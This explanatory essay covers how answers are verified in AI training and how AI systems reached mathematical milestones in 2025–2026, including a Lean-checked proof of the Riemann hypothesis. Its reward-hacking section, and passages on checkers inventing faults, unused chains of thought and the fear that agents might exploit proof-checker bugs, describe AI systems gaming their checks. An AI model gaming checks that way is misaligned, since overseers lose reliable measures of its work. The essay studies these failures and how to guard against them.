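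Checking an answer can be nearly as hard as finding one, or even harder, as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a contest problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for a program.

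### When models catch their own mistakes

A model can often correct itself if it can check its answer using a different method from the one that produced it. For example, it can put a solution back into the original equation or run a program. Rereading its own work is less reliable, because whatever misled the model the first time may mislead it again.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model was worse at finding faults in its own proofs than at fixing them. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. But it could improve the proof when given the checker's criticism.

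A checker can also reach the correct verdict but give useless advice. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a counting problem whose answer is 48. An untrained checker marked the answer 54 as incorrect, but then recalculated 54 in its explanation and concluded that the answer was right. A training program could use that verdict as a reward, but the explanation would not help a model revise its solution.

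Models make similar mistakes when they judge proofs by other models. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found two common failures. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed reasoning and accepted it, and sometimes it invented a missing justification and passed the proof as if the justification had been there. One of the instructions they tested made use of the second failure by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial.

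### Checking answers and checking steps

An outcome checker, like the one that marked R1-Zero's mathematics, looks only at the final answer. It can still make mistakes, because people write the same quantity in many ways. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested such programs on correct answers in altered notation. One rejected half of the answers whose spacing had changed. A simpler text comparison rejected only 4% of those, but 25% of the answers with rewritten fractions. Checkers also accepted some wrong answers, including 16% of the numbers that were off by one in one test.

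An outcome checker also gives full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning, such as the earlier solution in which two arithmetic errors cancelled out. Many proof problems have no final answer for it to check. A step checker, which researchers often call a process reward model, scores each step of the working instead. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that this matters for proofs because one false claim makes the whole argument unsound, even if every later step follows correctly from the one before.

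Small error rates add up over a long proof. If a step checker wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it rejects 39% of valid 50-step proofs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Similarly, Naik and colleagues found that instructions demanding strict step-by-step grading made judges reject many correct proofs, perhaps because the judges objected to apparent inconsistencies that were resolved elsewhere in the proof. GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over valid and invalid proofs, fell by 27%.

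Not every error ruins a proof. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a model's proof is often harmless. Checking a proof in parts is a compromise between judging every line and judging the whole. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) found that splitting proofs into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, helped models reject invalid proofs. Two levels of splitting gave most of the benefit.

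### Training a model to criticise proofs

DeepSeek trained a checker for proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The checker wrote a criticism and a score, and its reward was

1 − |its score − the experts' score|.

This let the checker earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself produced these ratings.

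The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Its reward, provided it followed the required format, was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of its self-assessment).

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model accurately describes what is wrong with it, and 0 if the model rates it as perfect. The model scores highest by fixing every fault it can find, and it still gains from reporting the faults it can't fix.

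As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to spot, so DeepSeek kept retraining the checker on new proofs. In the last two training rounds, the scores came from repeated checks and the meta-verifier instead of human graders. The finished model could improve its proofs over several rounds of revision using only its own criticism, as scored by DeepSeek's own checker. Self-correction without outside feedback is thus possible, but here it had to be trained, starting from human judgements.

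NVIDIA built on this design for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) dropped the reward for self-assessment and relied more on a panel of graders. Two differently trained versions of their model each graded a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if it received full marks all 16 times.

### How often checkers are wrong

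Kong and colleagues tested models on 888 proofs that experts had marked as valid or invalid. Most of the proofs were at the level of university courses and doctoral exams.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% |

Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at writing the undergraduate proofs but among the worst at rejecting invalid ones, so a model that writes proofs well doesn't necessarily check them well. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation agreed with the experts' only 55% of the time, so some correct rejections were partly luck.

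These proofs were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had selected ones on which a smaller model kept changing its verdict. The average of Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones was about 72% here, but 88% on the olympiad proofs that Naik and colleagues used. A checker's error rate therefore applies only to the kind of proofs it was tested on, and newer models may do better.

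People are not perfect checkers either. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into 48 solutions to American olympiad problems and had two people grade each one from 0 to 7. The two gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models matched the human grades that closely.

### When right answers are rare

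Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. If a share π of all candidates is right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02(1 − π)).

If 1% of 10,000 candidate answers are right, there are 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts 95 of the right answers and 198 of the wrong ones, so only 32% of accepted answers are right. The table's last column shows how rarely the checker would have to accept wrong answers for 95% of accepted answers to be right.

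| Candidates that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Wrong answers it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 5% |
| 10% | 84% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 32% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

A checker that works well on routine problems can therefore be almost useless on very hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same. A checker that accepted 2% of wrong ideas would have passed about 13 of Claude's 650 failed ideas for the Riemann hypothesis. If only 1% of candidate proofs were valid, then at the error rates Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, only 3% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

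Repeating the check helps if the errors are independent. Two independent checks would both accept a wrong answer only 0.04% of the time, which would raise the 32% in the table to 96%. Three checks would raise the bottom row from 0.5% to about 91%. But requiring unanimity also rejects some right answers. If each judge accepts 95% of valid proofs, 16 independent judges would unanimously accept only 44% of them.

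But similar models checking the same answer often make the same mistakes. If every judge accepts the same 1% of wrong answers, and only 0.01% of candidates are right, then adding judges cannot raise the share of accepted answers that are right above about 1%. Moshkov and colleagues saw judges share mistakes at the olympiad. The model panel used during the search and a separate model jury both estimated their system's score at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The difference came entirely from two problems on which both panels had credited proofs that the graders gave one point each.

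### Reward hacking

Training a model against a checker can make the checker's rare mistakes common. Suppose a model's usual method solves a problem 10% of the time, while one attempt in a thousand uses a trick that always fools the checker. The developers train the model in rounds on its own accepted answers, as in STaR. An attempt with the trick is ten times as likely to pass, so each round makes the trick ten times as common relative to the usual method. After three rounds the trick appears in about half the attempts, and after four in 91%.

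If the usual method has not improved in the meantime, the measured success rate has risen from 10% to 92%, while the true rate has fallen from 10% to about 1%. This can happen even if the model does not intend to cheat. At the start, the checker accepted only about 0.1% of wrong answers, far below the 2% in the earlier example. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker will work during training.

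Developers can make it harder for a model to find tricks that fool the checker by keeping some tests out of training, reading samples of accepted answers, and updating the checker as the model changes. Shao and colleagues used the meta-verifier to close one such loophole.

### Right answers and unused reasoning

A reward for right answers doesn't directly reward the model for reasoning well, or for using the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether RLVR improves the reasoning anyway. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise. To see whether a model used its chain of thought, they cut it off after each token and measured how likely the model then was to give its eventual answer. The causal importance of the reasoning is

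(1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where p_k is the probability of that answer after the first k of T tokens, and JS measures how much two probabilities differ. A value near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the working.

They also removed the answer from the working and gave the rest to another model. They counted the working as sufficient if that model reached the same answer with and without seeing the question.

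In the main experiment, which used a model with 3 billion parameters, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without written reasoning gave similar accuracy. These tasks probably didn't need written reasoning, so the result may not hold for problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. The researchers fixed the problem either by first training on a few good worked examples or by adding the two measures to the reward.

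Other experiments support the same conclusion. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes research by Subbarao Kambhampati's group in which replacing correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati suspects that the extra tokens mainly help a model retrieve something similar to a solution it has seen. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects some earlier criticism of reasoning models, saying it was based on obsolete systems, and thinks studying what the models can do is more productive. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute for the largest models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

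If an exact checker accepts an answer, flawed reasoning is no reason to doubt it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares this with AlphaFold, a program whose predictions of protein structures are useful even though nobody can follow how it makes them. But she also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where answers can't be checked this way. A doctor who can't quickly test a proposed diagnosis has to rely partly on the explanation, and an explanation that played no part in producing the diagnosis is little help. Valid reasoning is also better evidence that the method will work on the next problem than one right answer is. In a proof, the argument itself is the answer, so it has to be valid even if the chain of thought behind it was not.

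### Which fields should come first

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He says training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, checks take seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed.

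Andrej Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if it can make many attempts, start again after each one and receive an automatic reward for each. Traditional software automated work that people could specify as exact rules, and Karpathy expects AI models to automate work whose results can be verified.

Both arguments fit how RLVR works, since it needs many attempts and reliable grading. Wei's evidence from benchmarks is weaker. He notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. But benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular, so there are few to compare with the easy ones. His law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so if an easily checked problem stays unsolved, the law's defenders can always say it was not solvable yet.

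The four main ways of checking differ as follows.

| Check | Exactness | Speed | Cost per check | Practice problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost perfect for the formal statement | Usually seconds or minutes | Low | Many, but people or models must write them formally |
| Automatic score | Exact for what it measures, which may not be what people want | Milliseconds to hours | Usually low | Very many in programming and games |
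| Experiment | Limited by noise and design | Hours to years | Often high | Limited by past data and laboratory capacity |
| Human judgement | Varies with the judge and the task | Minutes to weeks | High for experts | Many tasks, but few with reliable marks |

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the intended question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem whose vague published wording left it unclear what Paul Erdős had meant to ask.

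A model can also get good practice in a field where nobody can quickly check answers to new problems. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a problem whose answer can be checked directly from a collection of similar problems with known answers. A model could practise diagnosis on old cases whose outcomes doctors already know. It would still have no fast way to check its diagnosis of the next patient, so the training might improve its first answer without making it useful to search through many possible answers.

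Easy checking is not enough, because a model trained with RLVR learns nothing from problems it never solves. If training data is scarce, that can include much of a field. The investment firm Founder Collective reports Wei's observation that AI is strong at competition mathematics but struggles to translate Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, and attributes the difference to how easily answers can be checked. Scarce text seems at least as good an explanation, since a base model trained on little Tlingit will produce few good translations to reinforce.

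Karpathy has reportedly widened his account to include the attention developers give a task, the data available for it and its economic value, according to *AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling*, a second-hand note on a talk he gave in 2026. The wider account fits the evidence better, but it makes prediction harder, because a company can decide to build practice tasks for a neglected field.

Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. A baker can judge a loaf in seconds, but much of the skill lies in feeling how the dough behaves, which people rarely write down and a language model can't practise. Many office jobs depend on similar knowledge, such as which client will object or why an earlier project failed. Models may still improve in fields where answers are hard to check, if skills learned elsewhere carry over or if other models trained on human judgements provide a usable reward. Such a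 reward is less suited to surpassing experts, because it can only favour improvements that the judges recognise.

If checking alone set the order, models would therefore surpass experts first in mathematics with formal proofs and in programming tasks with good automatic scores. Formal proofs can be checked more exactly, but programming has more practice material, so either could come first. Proofs in ordinary language would follow, then experimental science and medicine, where each result takes longer and costs more. Professional work that depends on judgement would come later still, and long projects last, because they give few final results to learn from and a bad early decision may not show for months.

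The prediction applies to tasks more than to whole professions. Checking that a legal citation exists takes seconds, while finding out whether a litigation strategy was wise may take years, so a model could surpass lawyers at citation long before it surpasses them at strategy.

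## Mathematics, where a program can check a proof

If easy checking determines which fields models master first, mathematics should be among them. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best language model they tested solved about 7% of them. A computer-science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) scored 90%. Less than four years later, DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved about 90% of even the hardest group of problems in the set.

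These are short questions with one final answer, and the questions and solutions have been online for years. A score of 90% is evidence that a model can match a very strong school competitor on familiar kinds of problem. It is only weak evidence of how the model compares with professional mathematicians, who rarely work on such questions.

### Olympiad proofs

Memory helps less at the IMO, because its six problems are new each year and contestants have to write full proofs. They work in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and each problem is worth seven points.

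| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Two mathematicians, for the company |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Official IMO graders |
| 2025 | Unreleased OpenAI model | 35 | Three former medallists, for the company |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's open system | 30 | Official IMO graders |

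AlphaProof adapted the method of AlphaGo Zero to Lean. A language model proposed steps of a proof, a search explored where they led, and Lean confirmed the proofs that worked. Training then made the model more likely to propose the steps in those proofs. Google DeepMind had another model turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements for AlphaProof to practice on. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was attempting. It solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth.

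The total was one point short of a gold medal, but the conditions were easier than the contestants'. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored exactly enough for gold, though 26 students scored higher.

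OpenAI's score is slightly weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's because OpenAI chose its own graders. NVIDIA's result in 2026 suggests that the choice of graders can matter, since the company's own model judges gave slightly higher marks than the official graders did. Even official marks cover only the written proofs, and the IMO said in 2025 that it could not confirm how much computation the companies had used or whether people had helped.

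The 2025 results show that models matched gold-medal school students when given the same amount of time. A research problem, unlike an olympiad problem, may take years, and nobody can guarantee beforehand that a solution is within reach.

### Research questions with known answers

Epoch AI's FrontierMath comes closer to professional work. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems whose answers a program can check against a key. The best model at the time solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

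The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections can hardly explain a rise from 5% to almost 98%, but they show that answer keys are unreliable at this level, even when specialists write them.

Few mathematicians could answer most Tier 4 problems, because the problems come from many specialities. A model that answers nearly all of them therefore has a broader command of research mathematics than any one person. But the answers were already known, and a model can reach the right number through an argument with a gap. Solving an open problem with a formal proof is stronger evidence on both counts.

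### What Lean checks

Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. To check a proof of a theorem, someone first writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, for example that the square of every even number is even. The proof can use anything in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.

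The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone can follow it. A wrong result can still pass if the formal statement differs from the question people had in mind, if the author has added an axiom without saying so, or if the kernel has a bug.

Formal proofs are also much longer than ordinary ones. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that a very large factor explains why computer scientists have formalised so few of their theorems. A model that can write Lean quickly removes much of that obstacle.

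### Erdős problems that were already solved, or easier than they looked

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems. Some are famous, but many have had little serious attention. GPT-5 found solutions to ten of them in papers that other people had already published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive described these in a post as solutions to unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and the executive deleted the post. Finding obscure papers is useful to mathematicians, but it is not evidence that a model can prove something new.

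The following month, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean within hours. The proof was new and correct, but it solved the version on the website, which was much easier than the version in an earlier paper. The harder version stayed open. Lean could not have detected the difference, because the formal statement matched the website's wording.

Even a new proof of an Erdős problem is weak evidence of surpassing experts if no expert had tried the problem.

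### The open problems of 2026

During 2026, models resolved better-known problems than before. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. In August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems.

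September's claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million for showing whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed. Alpöge and New York University's Tristan Buckmaster published papers proving that such breakdowns occur in some fluid equations if a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. OpenAI announced on the same day that its agents had resolved a "forced" version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one that includes an outside force, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The official description of the prize problem accepts a breakdown with a smooth force as an answer, so including a force does not by itself make the result less significant.

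The Navier–Stokes result is less certain than many headlines suggested. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone but wrote that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The society also pointed out that the paper, though written under OpenAI's name, acknowledges the work of mathematicians and models together. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. In December the Clay Institute still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled, and it has not awarded the prize.

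On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so those remain unconfirmed until people or programs have checked them.

Rival proofs about VP and VNP appeared in November. VP consists of families of polynomials that a short calculation can evaluate, and VNP is an apparently larger class. Whether the two classes differ is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Proving that VP and VNP differ would not settle P versus NP.

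### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result in the October release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had failed to prove the full hypothesis in August. Both hypotheses concern where the zeros of the zeta function lie, which determines how accurately mathematicians can predict the number of primes below a given number.

Let N(x) be the number of primes up to x and li(x) the standard estimate of that number, the integral of 1/log t up to x. The critical line, where the Riemann hypothesis places the zeros, consists of the numbers with real part 1/2, and the zeros it leaves aside are the negative even numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that

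|N(x) − li(x)| < √x × log x / (8π) for all x ≥ 2,657.

For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate gives about 78,628, an error of 130, which is within the formula's limit of about 550.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts stay below some fixed number θ less than 1. The error is then at most about x^θ, apart from a logarithmic factor. If θ were 0.9, the error at x = 10²⁰ could be around 10¹⁸, compared with around 10¹⁰ under the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even this weaker limit proved in his lifetime. OpenAI's proof came with a 199-page paper, in which researchers found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together before.

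Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge published a four-page note on his website and a proof of the full hypothesis in Lean. The full hypothesis implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so an error in OpenAI's paper would no longer put its conclusion in doubt.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note at length. Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting, where curves take the place of the whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each one. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

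Repeated zeros make this hard to carry over to the primes. Mathematicians check whether a function has a repeated zero by taking its derivative, but whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense, so the new proof needed a substitute.

Alpöge writes that he had been combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, one of them new and surprising, and that he guided the work to the right setting for them in the full problem. A chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, replaced the repeated zeros. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, proposing √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this step is the most likely to astonish other mathematicians, and that there were tens of comparable ones.

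By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction and Claude supplied much of the decisive mathematics. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. In a footnote, he warns that his description of those parts, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

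The note's timeline covers only 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants on 6 October to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge was still trying several approaches on 20 October, including one through the distribution of primes. The article dates the breakthrough to 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods, and the generalised version to the next day.

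The evidence for this division of labour is the word of Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who used an internal version of Claude. Anthropic was about to go public when he asked its chief executive whether he could announce the result, according to Mint (2026). He called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. These circumstances are a reason to be cautious about his account of who did what, but they don't affect whether the proof is correct, which anyone with enough computing power can check.

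### Checking 17 million lines

The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, more than anyone could read. The day after its release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" that it was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked.

They began with the formal statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it as part of a project on the zeta function and related functions. In words, the statement reads: for every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0, and s is not a negative even integer, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is a technicality, needed because the zeta function is infinite there but Lean has to assign some value to every input.

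People had therefore written and vetted the statement before Claude proved it, which avoids the trouble with the Erdős problems. The communities then put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it was identical to the theorem in Alpöge's files.

Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and got the same raw proof from them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms (the axiom of choice and two rules about equality), so nobody had assumed the hypothesis, or anything equivalent to it, in an extra axiom. Head Topics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

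The remaining worry was that Lean's kernel might have a bug, which was a realistic concern in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people had found several that year in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that it works.

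The communities ran several checkers on the raw proof, some written in different programming languages, because two independent programs are unlikely to share a bug. Con-leche accepted the whole proof in about three minutes, and an older checker called nanoda took 28. According to the joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), con-leche and a related checker cannot accept a false proof as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

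Some checking continued after the announcement. On 22 November, Sutherland's rerun of the full export in Lean's official kernel had not finished, but every check that had finished was successful, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). So many independent programs have successfully checked the proof that an error is very unlikely. Few human proofs of comparable difficulty have been checked as thoroughly, and for most of those the checking took months or years.

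The verified theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in regular sequences such as the numbers ending in 3. Keating considers the generalised version "vastly more important" than the original. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the theorems do not cover every wider class of functions for which mathematicians expect a similar result to hold.

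### A proof that nobody yet understands

Alpöge said he published no ordinary written proof because the machine-generated draft was unreadable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge intends to understand the argument and write it up himself.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a result is true. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and none of them depends on why the hypothesis is true. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof confirms all of them.

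But mathematicians also wanted a proof for the ideas it would require. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Alpöge's outline is right, the proof has at least the second, a connection between Stepanov's method and theta lifts. Keating thinks its ingredients are completely different from those of the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

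Any comparison of models with experts should separate proving a statement from inventing the concepts that explain it, because these are different skills and the greatest mathematicians are known at least as much for the second. The Lean proof shows that a mathematician working with a model surpassed every previous attempt to prove the hypothesis, but it doesn't yet show that a model can build theories. Explaining results is a recognised weakness of models, and researchers have complained that even the 199-page account of the quasi-Riemann proof was hard to learn from.

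Mathematicians are starting to understand the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft explanation for other mathematicians by 22 November. A later rewrite reduced the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than half a percent of its original length. Alpöge had predicted a massive simplification, and the rewrite suggests that most of the original lines were not essential to the argument. The new version is still as long as a large software project, but a team of specialists could work through it.

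The Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted the solution for its prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but says that the route to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute acknowledges that its rules predate modern proof checking but defends their principles, because it holds that acceptance comes from understanding as well as correctness. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said it is undecided whether Alpöge should receive the money.

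### How much the human contribution mattered

Alpöge is a professional number theorist, so we can't tell from the November proof what Claude would have done alone. The August attempt is a rough comparison. Claude produced only a partial result when Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked it to prove the full hypothesis, but it produced a full proof when Alpöge asked three months later.

Expert guidance may explain the difference, but other things had changed too. Alpöge had a newer idea to start from, he may have used a stronger model, and OpenAI had published hundreds of results in between. The first entry in his timeline is one of OpenAI's announcements. A fair test would give the same model and published mathematics to several people with different levels of expertise.

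Earlier human work also makes it harder to decide who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster attributed the underlying research programme to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not to any AI system, according to COIN360 (2026). He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had only wanted to coordinate the two releases. The dispute is about the conduct of people at two companies, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to work out who contributed what when the main accounts come from competitors.

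People may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof, in a manuscript of about 940 pages that Masullo wrote without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems. If the problems can be fixed, Claude's lead over the best human attempt will look like months or a few years, but otherwise the size of the lead is unknown.

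### Successes without a list of failures

The 2026 record is mostly successes that companies chose to announce. A list of solved problems usually leaves out the unsolved ones, though Anthropic did report the 650 failed ideas from August, so a mathematician can't tell from such a list what to expect from the model on the next problem.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection than the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that with earlier results one could suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody can have selected it after the fact. The proof alone doesn't show how many attempts it took or what they cost.

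In a test by Epoch AI with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems, or about 3%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4% to 10%. This low rate is consistent with the announcements, because a company that tried a thousand similar problems at a 3% success rate would solve about 30, enough for a striking list.

Yates expects people to remember the Riemann proof as the moment AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". But mathematicians need a colleague or an assistant to be reliable, and the 3% figure is more relevant to that. Even so, 3% is not necessarily below expert level. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians have had at least thirty years to work on any of his problems that remain open. A specialist who spent a fixed amount of time on each of 68 such problems, most outside their own field, would probably solve very few.

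## Programming and other tasks with an automatic score

A computer can check a program by running it on thousands of test inputs and timing it. If models overtake experts first where answers are easiest to check, they should overtake programmers early, and in contests they have. Under the same limits as the contestants, a version of o1 was only about average at the 2024 informatics olympiad. A year later, an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 contestants. In July 2026, another beat some of the best competitive programmers in the world.

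### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

The Japanese company AtCoder holds the finals every year and splits them into two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that must compute exact answers to mathematically difficult problems. In the heuristic division, they all work on one open-ended task and try to get the highest score. AtCoder invited 12 people to each division in 2026, based on their 2025 contest results.

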